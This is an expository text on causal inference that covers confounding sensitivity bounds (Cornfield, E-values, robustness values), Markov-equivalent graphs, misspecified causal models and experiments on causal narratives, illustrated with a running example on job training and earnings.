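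Both studies concern conditional queries, such as the probability of a disease given a test result, not interventions. The difference is important when the evidence is rare. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test always detects it. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, about half of those who test positive have the disease. If it is 1%, only about 9% do. But if a vaccine eliminated the disease, the predicted share of people testing positive would be 0.1% or 1%, a difference of less than one percentage point.

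Conditioning on an event involves dividing by its probability. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) proves that this can multiply the total variation distance between two distributions by up to 2 divided by that probability. The bound for interventions has no such division. Chan and Darwiche's limit on the log-odds still applies to interventions, because cutting the arrows into X leaves another network of the same kind. The experimental findings carry over less easily, since accurate diagnosis is a different goal from accurately predicting the size of an effect.

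### How shared data narrow the dispute

If the colleague's 0.4 is a belief about the workers who supplied the data, unlimited observations would settle the dispute, as long as the chain is right and has no hidden common causes. With finite samples, the analysts' estimates converge gradually, because the typical error of an estimated weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

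Suppose each analyst's initial belief about the weight on Z → Y is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0.6 for the economist and 0.4 for the colleague. They survey 100 workers and get an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.08. By Bayes' rule, the economist's mean stays at 0.60 and the colleague's moves to about 0.52, so the gap between their predictions falls from 0.10 to 0.04. With 10,000 workers, the gap would be less than 0.001.

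This works only if neither analyst has ruled out the true value from the start. If the colleague's claim is about another region, a small survey there is more likely to change her mind than a large survey of the original workers.

### Interventions that the data rarely contain

Convergence can also be very slow if few people in the data received the treatment whose effect the analysts want to predict. In the earlier job-training example, analysts have to adjust for motivation. If only 1% of the unmotivated half of the population enrolled, unmotivated people who took the course would make up 0.5% of the records.

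If the recorded outcome changes for 0.1% of all the records, all within that small group, the group's employment rate moves by 20 percentage points, because those records make up a fifth of the group. Predicting the effect of enrolling everybody means applying the group's rate to the whole unmotivated half of the population, so the predicted employment rate moves by 10 points. A change of 0.001 in the data therefore changes the prediction by 0.10, which is 0.001 divided by the 1% chance of enrolling.

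*Two Layers of Instability in Causal Estimation* (Bellot, 2026) gives a general version of this. When Z is the common cause to adjust for, a small change in the data can alter the predicted outcome by an amount proportional to 1/P(x | z), at the value of Z where X = x is rarest. The same holds with the causes of X in place of Z when the graph has no hidden common causes. Bellot also shows that effects in graphs with hidden common causes can be still more sensitive, even when data can in principle determine them. Some of the instability comes from the estimation method. If a method in effect picks the best-fitting model and reports its effect, the estimate can jump when a tiny change in the data makes another model fit slightly better.

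It is also hard to find out which analyst is right when the cases they disagree about are rare. *Learning and Sampling of Atomic Interventions from Observations* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2020) constructs two models with the same graph, in which Z affects X and both affect Y. Z is a fair coin flip, and X differs from Z only with a small probability α. When X and Z match, both models give Y = 1 a probability of 0.5. When they differ, the probability is 0.5 + ε in one model and 0.5 − ε in the other.

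With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the models' observational distributions are 0.002 apart in total variation. But the intervention do(X = 1) creates a mismatch in half of all cases, and the models then predict probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for Y = 1. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that telling the models apart takes on the order of 1/(αε²) observations, which is 10,000 here. If mismatches made up half the data, the formula would give 200.

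When a treatment never occurs in some group, even unlimited data cannot show its effect there. Geraldo Bastías describes the requirement, known as positivity or overlap, that some comparable people receive the treatment and others do not. A linear model can still predict the outcome of treating the group by extending a line fitted to other people, but two analysts who extend different curves can disagree indefinitely about that prediction.

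Like rare treatments, linear models with hidden common causes can magnify small errors in the data. *Stability of Linear Structural Equation Models of Causal Inference* (Sankararaman, Louis and Goyal, 2019) proves that the weights can be recovered stably in one class of such models, under a condition that randomly chosen weights often satisfy. But it also gives a four-variable example in which the error can grow without limit.

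### Weights that no amount of data will settle

So far, the data could in principle determine the weights. With a hidden common cause, they often cannot. Suppose the survey recorded training and earnings but not skill, and both analysts accept that family background affects training with weight *p* and earnings with weight *q*. All the variables are standardised. By Wright's rule, the correlation *r* between training and earnings is the effect of training plus *pq*, so:

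effect of training = *r* − *pq*

The survey shows that *r* is 0.3, but gives no information about how to divide it between the two parts:

| Weight on training, *p* | Weight on earnings, *q* | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the hidden cause might be a disadvantage that makes people eligible for training but lowers their pay. Every row fits the correlation perfectly, so the correlation does not limit the effect unless someone assumes a limit on *p* or *q*.

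The weights on the arrows from family background affect the prediction, even though those arrows are not on a directed path from training to earnings. They would be irrelevant if the analysts already knew the weights along the path, but the survey fixes only the sum of *pq* and the effect of training. An analyst who raises *pq* therefore has to lower the effect of training by the same amount.

As the earlier list of alternatives to the chain showed, a survey that also recorded skill would narrow the possibilities but still allow a hidden common cause of training and skill. If that cause had a weight of 0.5 on each, the effect of training on skill would be 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the effect of training on earnings would be 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

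### Fisher and Cornfield on smoking

A famous dispute about a hidden common cause began as a dispute about structure. By the mid-1950s, studies had found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers, and many researchers concluded that smoking was the cause. The statistician Ronald Fisher disagreed. In letters reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959), he worried that a "catastrophic and complacent howler" would discredit statistics, and he offered two other explanations. Early, undetected disease might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke, which would reverse the causal arrow, or a person's genes might affect both smoking and cancer.

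Fisher had some evidence that genes affect smoking. In German data on male twins, 24% of identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 51% of non-identical pairs. Critics suggested that identical twins copy each other more. Fisher replied with a second set of twins, mostly women, which included 27 identical pairs separated at or shortly after birth. Smoking habits were alike in 23 of the separated pairs and in 21 of the 26 identical pairs who grew up together. As evidence that genes affect cancer, he pointed out that different strains of mice get different cancers and that blood group A is associated with stomach cancer in humans.

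In the notation above, Fisher had argued that *p* and *q* were not zero, but he had not shown that they were large enough. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues examined their size in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009). According to Zwahlen's *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (2009), they cited a lung cancer risk about nine times as high for smokers as for non-smokers, and about 60 times as high for heavy smokers. They then calculated how much more common a hidden trait would have to be among smokers to produce such figures.

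The argument takes only a little algebra. Suppose smoking has no effect, and a gene multiplies the risk of cancer by *t*. A fraction *f*₁ of smokers have the gene, compared with a smaller fraction *f*₀ of non-smokers. The relative risk for smokers would then be:

RR = (*f*₁*t* + 1 − *f*₁) / (*f*₀*t* + 1 − *f*₀)

The numerator is at most *t* and the denominator is at least 1, so RR cannot exceed *t*. Rearranging the formula shows that RR cannot exceed *f*₁/*f*₀ either. To explain a ninefold risk, the gene would have to multiply the risk of cancer at least nine times and also be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 12% of non-smokers had it, 108% of smokers would need to have it, which is impossible. To explain the sixtyfold risk of heavy smokers, fewer than 2% of non-smokers could have it.

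Some later versions of this condition are much weaker. *The impossible confounder*, which applies it to the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines, requires only that the product of the two ratios be at least the observed relative risk. A trait that was three times as common among smokers and tripled the risk of cancer would meet that requirement for a relative risk of 9, but it could produce a relative risk of at most 1.8.

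The bound did not prove that smoking causes cancer. It did not address Fisher's idea that the causation ran the other way, and Cornfield and colleagues had to add that nobody could suggest a trait that met the conditions. Zwahlen writes that they could not refute every counterargument and that no single source of evidence settled the debate. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives most of the credit to time trends, since lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades. Fisher answered that the rise over time and the difference between smokers and non-smokers need not have the same cause. His logic was right, but it does not weaken the bound, which uses only the difference between smokers and non-smokers.

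### The E-value and the robustness value

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, is the modern version of Cornfield's argument. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) defines it as the minimum strength of association, on the risk ratio scale, that a hidden common cause would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed association completely. Both associations are measured after adjustment for the recorded variables.

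The formula follows from the gene example. If the gene is *s* times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk by *t*, the relative risk is largest when every smoker has the gene, and it is then *st*/(*s* + *t* − 1). Setting *s* and *t* equal and solving gives the formula in *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018):

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a relative risk of 9, the E-value is 17.5. This is higher than Cornfield's nine because the E-value assumes that both associations are equally strong, and one of them can be as low as nine only if the other is enormous. For weaker effects, the E-value can be close to 1. In a study of air pollution and mortality, *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) reports a rate ratio of 1.089 for exposure at 9 rather than 5 micrograms per cubic metre, which has an E-value of 1.40.

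One objection to the E-value is that it only transforms the relative risk and contains no information about which hidden causes exist, so a reader has to know the subject to judge whether 1.40 is a lot. It can also mislead readers who treat it as a minimum for each association separately. In the pollution study, a common cause with a ratio of only 1.2 for exposure would be enough if its ratio for mortality were about 1.96. Several weak hidden causes could also reach the threshold together. An E-value does not cover reversed arrows or errors in who was included in the study. The 2023 review also describes the G-value, which measures how large the error from all such sources would have to be to change the conclusion.

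*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) criticises sensitivity analysis for being "largely descriptive rather than inferential" and proposes calculating the probability that the hidden common cause is stronger than the E-value. This gives a more direct answer, but analysts need prior beliefs about the strength of a cause nobody has measured. If those beliefs differ, more of the same data may not resolve the disagreement.

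For linear models, Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed a similar measure in *Making sense of sensitivity* (2020). Their robustness value is the share of variance that a hidden common cause would have to explain, both in the treatment and in what the treatment leaves unexplained of the outcome, to reduce the estimated effect to zero. With no other variables in the regression, it is:

robustness value = ½ × (√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²), where *f*² = *r*²/(1 − *r*²)

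For *r* = 0.3, the threshold is about 27%. The hidden cause with *p* = *q* = 0.5 explains 25% of the variance in training and 21% of the remaining variance in earnings. Both shares are slightly below the threshold, so a small positive effect of 0.05 remains.

Cinelli and Hazlett also suggest comparing the hidden cause with a measured one. An economist might argue that family background is unlikely to explain more of who gets trained than age does. The comparison gives the number some meaning, but it relies on a judgment that researchers cannot check against the data, and they may have measured age because it was easy to measure rather than because it was important. Shares of variance also depend on the population, so family background will explain less in a survey of people who all grew up in similar homes.

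Under both measures, a conclusion fails when the effect reaches zero. But two analysts may agree that training helps and disagree about how much. In that case, each can state a range for *p* and *q*. If the colleague thinks that both lie between 0.2 and 0.4, then *pq* is between 0.04 and 0.16, and the effect of training is between 0.14 and 0.26. If the scheme is worth its cost at any effect above 0.10, she and the economist can both support it.

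## Tracing a disagreement about structure to the prediction

In a linear model, a small disagreement about one weight usually leads to a small disagreement about the effect. A disagreement about an arrow has no comparable size, so to find out how much it matters, the analysts each have to fit their own graph to the shared data, apply the intervention to the fitted model and compare their predictions.

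### Equivalent graphs with different predictions

In the running example, the economist's chain, her colleague's fork and the reverse chain all fit the data equally well, with the weights given earlier. To apply do(X = 1), the colleague deletes the arrow from skill to training. No arrow leads out of training in her graph, so expected earnings stay at zero, whereas the economist predicts 0.30. The same procedure gives the effects of raising skill or earnings by one standard deviation:

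| Effect | Chain, X → Z → Y | Fork, X ← Z → Y | Reverse chain, X ← Z ← Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on earnings | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill on earnings | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Skill on training | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Earnings on training | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

How much the predictions differ depends on the intervention. The economist and her colleague disagree about training, but both expect a gain of 0.60 from a scheme that raises skill directly. Someone who believes in the reverse chain agrees with the colleague that training does nothing for earnings, but expects no gain from raising skill either. Two different graphs always imply different predictions for some intervention, as Ambuehl and colleagues point out, though it may be one that nobody is considering.

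A larger survey would not help, because the three graphs are Markov equivalent. Surveying ten million workers would make the economist more certain of her 0.30 without making the colleague any less certain of zero.

Further assumptions can distinguish between structures that fit the data equally well. If the errors are not normal, for example, the residuals provide evidence of an arrow's direction. If the chain is true, regressing skill on training leaves a residual that is independent of training. The reverse regression leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with skill but still depends on it, because skill and the residual contain the same two error terms. This difference disappears when the errors are normal, and Ni warns that errors close to normal provide little information in a finite sample.

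Another assumption is that all the errors have the same variance. Variance then builds up from cause to effect, so the variable with the smallest variance has no causes in the graph. This works even with normal errors, but it depends on the units. Measuring training in days instead of hours changes its variance without changing any arrow, and standardising every variable, as in the running example, removes the information.

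### Mediator or common cause

Reversing an arrow can also change the sign of a prediction. Suppose a survey in another region finds correlations of 0.5 between training and skill and 0.6 between skill and earnings, as before, but only 0.2 between training and earnings. The chain, the fork and the reverse chain all imply a correlation of 0.30 between training and earnings, so none of them fits the survey. The analysts therefore put an arrow between every pair of variables. This graph implies no conditional independences, so it can fit any three correlations, whichever way its arrows point.

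The economist still thinks that training builds skill, which makes skill a mediator. The colleague still thinks that firms choose skilled workers for training, which makes skill a common cause. In both graphs, training and skill are the causes of earnings, so both analysts run the same regression and get the same weights:

weight on Z → Y = (0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.67
weight on X → Y = (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = −0.13

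The economist and the colleague use the same regression output, and the direct effect is −0.13 in both graphs. The economist adds the route through skill, which contributes 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33, gets a total effect of +0.20, and would fund the course. In the colleague's graph, the arrow runs from skill to training and the intervention cuts it, so her total effect is just the direct effect of −0.13, and she would close the course.

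If earnings affect training, the effect of training on earnings is zero. The table also includes an analyst who thinks that both training and higher pay build skill:

| Role of skill | Arrows | Weight between X and Y | Total effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | X → Z, Z → Y, X → Y | −0.13 | +0.20 |
| Common cause | Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Common effect | X → Z, Y → Z, X → Y | +0.20 | +0.20 |
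| Common cause, with Y affecting X | Z → X, Z → Y, Y → X | −0.16 | 0 |

The weight between training and earnings takes three different values from the same data, because a weight in a linear model is a regression coefficient and the graph determines which regression to run. An analyst whose graph makes skill a cause of earnings holds skill fixed and gets −0.13, while one whose graph makes it an effect of earnings leaves it out and gets +0.20. If both reported their figures as "the direct effect of training", they would seem to disagree about a weight. More data would not bring the figures together, because each is the correct answer to a different regression.

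A dispute about a weight would have to be very large to change the prediction as much. In the economist's graph, the sensitivity of the total effect to the weight on Z → Y is 0.5. To bring her prediction down from +0.20 to −0.13 by changing that weight alone, someone would have to lower it from 0.67 to zero, and so deny that skill affects earnings.

### The largest possible gap

With two variables, the gap between the predicted probabilities can be almost 1. Suppose a machine jams on 1% of days, and one of its parts overheats on exactly those days. Let X = 1 mean that the part overheats and Y = 1 that the machine jams, so X and Y are always equal and P(Y = 1) = 0.01.

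Two engineers disagree about whether the heat causes the jams or the jams cause the heat. Both of their models fit the records perfectly. If someone heats the part on purpose, the engineer who blames the heat predicts a jam with probability 1, while the other predicts one with probability 0.01, the same as on any other day. The total variation distance between their models is 0 for the records and 0.99 under do(X = 1). The second distance would be even closer to 1 if jams were rarer.

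The earlier bound for conditional probabilities does not apply here, because it requires the two models to have the same graph. More records would not help either, although they would if the problem were a rare treatment.

The engineers' predictions are much closer for do(X = 0). If someone keeps the part cool, one engineer predicts no jams and the other predicts jams on 1% of days. The size of a disagreement about structure therefore depends on which value the analysts would set, even for one pair of variables.

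### When a wrong graph does no harm

A wrong graph can still give the right answer to a particular question. The economist Ran Spiegler states a condition for this in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* He considers people who fit a graph to unlimited data by taking the probabilities of each variable given its parents and multiplying them together. The resulting joint distribution may be wrong because the graph may leave out a parent that matters.

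The fitted model is guaranteed to have the right joint distribution over a set of variables C if and only if C is an ancestral clique in the graph or in a Markov equivalent graph. A clique is a set in which an arrow joins every pair of variables, and it is ancestral if no member has a parent outside the set.

The condition is sufficient because, if C is an ancestral clique, the factors for its members follow the chain rule of probability, which holds for every distribution, and the factors for all the other variables sum to 1. Equivalent graphs produce the same fitted distribution, so only one of them needs to meet the condition.

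According to Ambuehl and colleagues, someone who sets X and cares about Y will predict the consequences correctly if X and Y together form such an ancestral clique and the person observes no other variables before acting. Strictly, the condition guarantees only a correct prediction of P(y | x), which equals P(y | do(x)) if nothing in the records affects both X and Y, for instance because a lottery decided who got the training.

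Suppose there was such a lottery in the region with the second survey, and the economist's mediator graph is true. The total effect of training on earnings is then 0.20. Consider two analysts with wrong graphs:

- One believes that higher pay builds skill, and draws X → Y, X → Z and Y → Z. Training and earnings form an ancestral clique, so this analyst correctly predicts 0.20 despite having an arrow the wrong way round.
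- The other draws the chain X → Z → Y. Every arrow in it is correct, but the direct arrow from training to earnings is missing, so training and earnings are not a clique. This analyst predicts 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, half as much again as the true effect.

The two analysts differ on other questions. The analyst with the reversed arrow predicts that raising skill would not change earnings, but the true effect is 0.67. The analyst with the chain correctly predicts the effect of training on skill, because training and skill form an ancestral clique in the chain.

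The example also suggests that including an extra arrow is safer than omitting a true one. Spiegler (2014) notes in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* that a graph that differs from the truth only by having extra arrows never leads to biased beliefs, since the effects of those arrows can be estimated as zero. However, the analyst has more weights to estimate, which matters when data are limited. The result also does not apply to a graph that reverses a true arrow.

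A good record of forecasting averages is weak evidence that an analyst has the right graph. Spiegler proves that a fitted graph gives correct average forecasts of every variable, whatever the true distribution, if and only if it has no unshielded colliders. The chain, the fork and the reverse chain have none, so all three would forecast averages correctly even though their predictions about training are completely different. If the data are jointly normal, average forecasts are correct under any graph.

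When the data are not normal, an unshielded collider can cause lasting bias. In Spiegler's example, the public believes that the central bank's policy and output are unrelated causes of inflation, but the policy also affects output through unexpected inflation. Because the public overlooks this link, the bank can find a policy that leads people to underestimate inflation on average, which raises output.

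### How far a false chain can exaggerate

The chain in the second survey predicts a correlation of 0.30 between training and earnings, but the true correlation is 0.20. Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2019), in *Cheating with (Recursive) Models*, ask how large such an error can get. They imagine an analyst who wants to show that two variables are strongly related and can choose the variables in between. The analyst cannot tamper with the data and estimates every regression correctly on an unlimited sample.

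Suppose an analyst fits the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ to three standardised variables, but X₁ and X₃ are actually uncorrelated. The chain implies that the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is the product of the other two correlations, ρ₁₂ρ₂₃. Because X₁ and X₃ are uncorrelated, they account for separate shares of the variance of X₂, ρ₁₂² and ρ₂₃², which cannot add up to more than 1. The product is largest when each share is one half. Both correlations are then 0.71, and the chain implies a correlation of 0.50 between X₁ and X₃, when the true correlation is zero. This happens when X₂ is proportional to the sum of X₁ and X₃.

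For longer chains and other true correlations, we can picture each standardised variable as an arrow of length 1, and the correlation between two variables as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If the true correlation between X₁ and Xₙ is *r*, the angle between their arrows is arccos *r*. A chain from X₁ to Xₙ has *n* − 1 steps, and the correlation it implies between them is the product of the cosines of the angles between successive variables.

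The angles of the steps must add up to at least arccos *r*, because no detour is shorter than the direct route. The cosine falls as an angle grows, so the analyst wants a total of exactly arccos *r*. The logarithm of the cosine is a concave function, so for a fixed total the product is largest when all the steps are equal. (Negative correlations along the way do not help, since an even number of them can be made positive by reversing the scales of variables in the middle.) The maximum is therefore:

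(cos(arccos *r* / (*n* − 1)))^(*n* − 1)

Eliaz and colleagues prove that no other system of linear regressions on *n* variables without loops can do better, provided that the fitted model gets the mean and variance of each variable right. Some values are:

| Variables in the chain | Largest implied correlation if the truth is 0 | Largest implied correlation if the truth is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
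| 5 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A chain of five variables can thus make a clearly negative relationship look strongly positive. As the number of variables grows, the limit approaches 1 regardless of the true relationship.

These are worst cases, but an analyst with many variables to choose from can get close to them. Eliaz and colleagues used World Health Organization data on countries in 2009, in which the size of the urban population has almost no correlation with deaths from liver cancer among men. A chain that puts coal consumption between the two implies a correlation of 0.43. The chain is also a plausible story, in which cities burn coal and the coal causes cancer. The largest false correlation was modest when the analyst had only ten candidates for the middle variable, but it approached the limit of 0.50 with hundreds of candidates.

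Anyone with the urbanisation data can expose the false chain by checking the correlation between its two ends. The danger is greater when nobody can measure that correlation yet. In another of their examples, a drug company wants to show that a new drug improves ten-year survival. It can measure how the dose affects various biomarkers, and older records show how those biomarkers relate to survival, but it must wait ten years to compare dose and survival directly. A company that picks the biomarker that makes the drug look best could claim an effect for a drug that has none.

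A graph can pass every available test and still be wrong if the analysts have left out a common cause. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) gives an example in which an MBA has no effect on earnings, but able and sociable people both take MBAs and earn more. A business school shows an employee data on MBAs, earnings and years of experience. MBAs and experience are unrelated in general but related among people with the same earnings, which is the pattern a collider produces. If the employee assumes that there are no hidden common causes, the only graph that fits is MBA → earnings ← experience, so the MBA appears to raise earnings.

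An employer who wants to correct this impression has to produce data on every common cause of MBAs and earnings. Telling the employee about ability is not enough, because MBAs and earnings remain correlated among equally able people. Burkovskaya and Starkov conclude that establishing a causal link is often much easier than ruling one out. They also prove that a careful listener, who accepts an arrow only when the data rule out the alternatives, can never come to believe the exact reverse of a true causal relationship. The proof assumes that the listener sees the true joint distribution of the chosen variables, so it is less reassuring for people who work with small samples.

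### How acting on a wrong graph changes the data

In all these examples, the analysts' beliefs don't affect the data. But people who act on a graph may also produce the data they later fit it to. Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, illustrates this with an example he calls the Dieter's Dilemma.

A person decides each day whether to take a dietary supplement. She is healthy half the time, whether or not she takes it. A chemical in her blood is abnormal only when she is unhealthy and has not taken the supplement, so the supplement hides a symptom without treating anything. The true graph is supplement → chemical ← health. She mistakes the symptom for the cause, so she believes the graph is supplement → chemical → health.

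To estimate the benefit of the supplement, she fits her graph to her own history. The supplement raises the chance of a normal chemical level from 50% to 100%. She has never been healthy with an abnormal level, so the perceived benefit is half of her chance of being healthy when the level is normal. That chance depends on her habits. If she takes the supplement on a fraction *q* of days, it is:

P(healthy | normal) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1 / (1 + *q*)

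The more often she takes the supplement, the more unhealthy days have a normal chemical level, and the less a normal level seems to matter:

| Share of days with the supplement | P(healthy, given a normal level) | Perceived benefit | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 67% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Suppose the supplement costs her 0.30 each day she takes it, on a scale where a healthy day is worth 1. If she rarely takes it, it seems worth the money and she takes it more, but if she always takes it, it seems a waste and she cuts back. She settles at taking it on 67% of days, where the perceived benefit equals the cost. For any cost *k* between 0.25 and 0.5, that share is (1 − 2*k*)/(2*k*). Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that generates the data that seem to justify it. At a cost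 of 0.30, she loses an average of 0.20 a day on a supplement that has no effect.

Comparing her health on days with and without the supplement would reveal the mistake immediately. Spiegler suggests people may not make this comparison because their causal model draws their attention to other correlations, or because they only have data on the chemical. Ambuehl and colleagues note that the model assumes she holds to her graph dogmatically. It is therefore more convincing for outcomes that are slow or hard to observe than for a headache.

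Analysts can also use the table to detect a wrong graph. Under the modularity assumption, if the chemical caused health, changing how often she took the supplement would leave P(healthy | normal) unchanged. In the table, it falls from 1.00 to 0.50. When an estimated weight shifts every time a policy changes, an arrow in the graph may be pointing the wrong way.

Spiegler's 2014 paper gives a similar example about a government. Public debt is high only when the government spends freely and growth is slow, and spending has no effect on growth. A government that believes debt causes slow growth will wrongly conclude that austerity helps growth. An adviser with the correct graph would recommend spending based on the same figures, and the size of their disagreement would depend on how often the government had chosen austerity in the past.

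### Experiments on people

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people's choices depend on the causal graph they have in mind. Hagmayer and Sloman's *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009) reports four experiments. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure of the situation they read about, rather than on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. The other two showed that people treat their own choices much as they treat outside interventions.

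The fourth experiment compared two equivalent graphs. Participants read about three variables that formed either a chain, with an action at the start, or a fork, with the action as one of two effects, and then judged whether the middle variable was present. When they learned only that the action had occurred, their judgments were the same for both graphs. When someone had chosen the action or been forced into it, participants thought the middle variable was more likely to be present under the chain. Both sets of judgments are correct, since an action can bring about its effects but not its causes.

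But people do not always treat equivalent graphs as equivalent. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a study in which Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a girl is more likely to have blue eyes if her mother does, or a mother if her daughter does. The two probabilities should be equal, but most people who saw a difference thought the first was higher. Two people who disagree about the direction of an arrow might therefore make different forecasts even when nobody intervenes and their forecasts should match.

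In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) tested whether a story about causes can change how people act on data they can see. Participants saw a table of 16 equally common cases with three variables: a choice between blue and green, a symbol, and a light that was on or off. The light was on in half the blue cases and half the green cases. One symbol appeared only when the choice was blue and the light was on. The true graph is therefore choice → symbol ← light, the same structure as in the Dieter's Dilemma.

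Participants then chose what percentage of the time blue would come up. They received a dollar if the light came on, minus a cost that rose with the distance from 50%. Since the colour made no difference, 50% was the best choice, and anyone could find this out by counting cases.

Some participants read a story suggesting a chain, in which blue produces the symbol and the symbol turns on the light. Others read one suggesting that the choice and the symbol affect the light separately. Both stories pointed to real patterns in the table. Fitting each graph to the table gives these predictions:

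| Graph | P(light on) after blue | P(light on) after green | Best percentage of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Choice → symbol → light | 0.67 | 0.33 | 75 |
| Choice → light ← symbol | 0.25 | 0.38 to 0.63 | 22 to 41 |

The last row has ranges because the table has no cases that combine green with the special symbol, so people have to guess what would happen. Both false graphs fail Spiegler's condition. The chain has no arrow between the choice and the light, while the other graph has one but also makes the symbol a cause of the light.

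The two stories moved people's choices in opposite directions, as the fitted graphs predict. The results were similar among 1,527 people online and 103 university students in a laboratory. In another table, green turned on the light in two thirds of cases and blue in one third, so the best answer was 25% blue. Even there, the chain story led many people to choose blue more than half the time.

Both stories ended by recommending a colour, so people might simply have been following instructions. To check, Charles and Kendall also showed the chain story with a table that did not contain the pattern it described. They excluded people whose responses suggested they followed a story regardless of the data, which left 803 of the 1,527 online participants. They conclude that inattention and a wish to please the experimenters do not explain the effect. Ambuehl and colleagues are more cautious about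 an earlier version of the study, because a recommendation alone had a similar effect to one with a causal explanation.

The experiment also bears on the theory of political disagreement in *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018), where the public debates sanctions against a hostile country. In the model, sanctions do not affect whether the regime falls, but nationalism is strong only when there are sanctions and the regime survives. One camp wants to lift sanctions because it believes they feed nationalism, which helps the regime survive. The other treats nationalism as an independent influence on the regime and believes sanctions can work when nationalism is weak. Both camps fit their causal graphs to the same history. Eliaz and Spiegler assume that the public adopts whichever story and policy together offer more hope, so opinion can swing between the two camps.

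Charles and Kendall found less switching than this theory suggests. When people saw both stories, their average choices fell between those of the two groups that had seen only one. In a version of the experiment that asked for beliefs, 92% of participants gave some probability to each graph.

Before reading a story, about half of the participants had already wrongly moved away from 50% in the direction of the chain. When Charles and Kendall asked people to write advice for later participants, about half of the advice described a causal relationship that did not exist, and about 15% closely resembled the chain story. Participants who wrote such advice made mistakes themselves and misled the people who received it.

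The theory is better at predicting the general direction of behavior than its exact pattern. Ambuehl and colleagues describe Ambuehl and Huang's tests of the Dieter's Dilemma. Anyone who believes that the supplement works through the chemical should also believe that it does nothing once the chemical level is fixed, but participants' beliefs were inconsistent with this rule. Their beliefs did not fit a weighted mixture of graphs either. When the experimenters changed the setting so that the theory predicted participants would take the worthless action more often, they did, but the increase was much smaller than predicted.

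## Measuring how much of the gap comes from structure

Two analysts' predictions can differ because of their graphs, their weights or both. If the analysts have shared data, they can separate the two parts by refitting. Each keeps their own graph but re-estimates its weights from the data, then repeats the prediction. If *a* and *b* are the predictions they first stated, and *a*′ and *b*′ are the refitted ones, then:

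a − b = (a′ − b′) + [(a − a′) − (b − b′)]

The difference between the refitted predictions, a′ − b′, comes from structure, because the two models are fitted to the same data and differ only in their graphs. The part in square brackets comes from weights. It compares how far each analyst's stated prediction departs from their own refitted prediction.

Suppose the economist took a weight of 0.6 for X → Z (training → skill) from an older study. She predicts an effect on earnings of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while her colleague, who believes in the fork, predicts zero. If they both refit their models to the data in the running example, the chain predicts 0.30 and the fork still predicts zero. Structure therefore accounts for 0.30 of the original 0.36 gap, and weights account for the remaining 0.06.

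The two parts can also offset each other. In the second survey, refitting gives +0.20 for the economist's mediator graph and −0.13 for her colleague's common-cause graph. If the colleague has not fitted her graph and guesses that the direct effect is +0.20, the two analysts agree on the prediction. But the structural part is +0.33 and the weight part is −0.33, so their agreement will end when the colleague fits her graph to the data. Reporting both parts with their signs is therefore better than reporting the percentage of a gap that is structural.

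The split between structure and weights applies to one intervention at a time. When refitted, the chain and the fork both give 0.60 for the effect of skill on earnings, so any gap in predictions about a scheme that raises skill directly must come from weights. A departure from the refitted value isn't necessarily a mistake, since the analyst may be predicting for another region.

The analysts also need to agree on how to refit, because different methods can give different answers if a graph is wrong. In the second survey, multiplying the weights along the chain gives 0.30. But training has no parents in the chain, so an analyst could also regress earnings on training without adjusting for anything, which gives 0.20. *Marginal integration for nonparametric causal inference* (2014) compares the two approaches on simulated graphs with deliberate errors. Adjusting for the parents of X was less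 sensitive to wrong arrows than following the paths, and its advantage grew with the number of errors. An analyst may have the parents of X roughly right even if much of the remaining graph is wrong.

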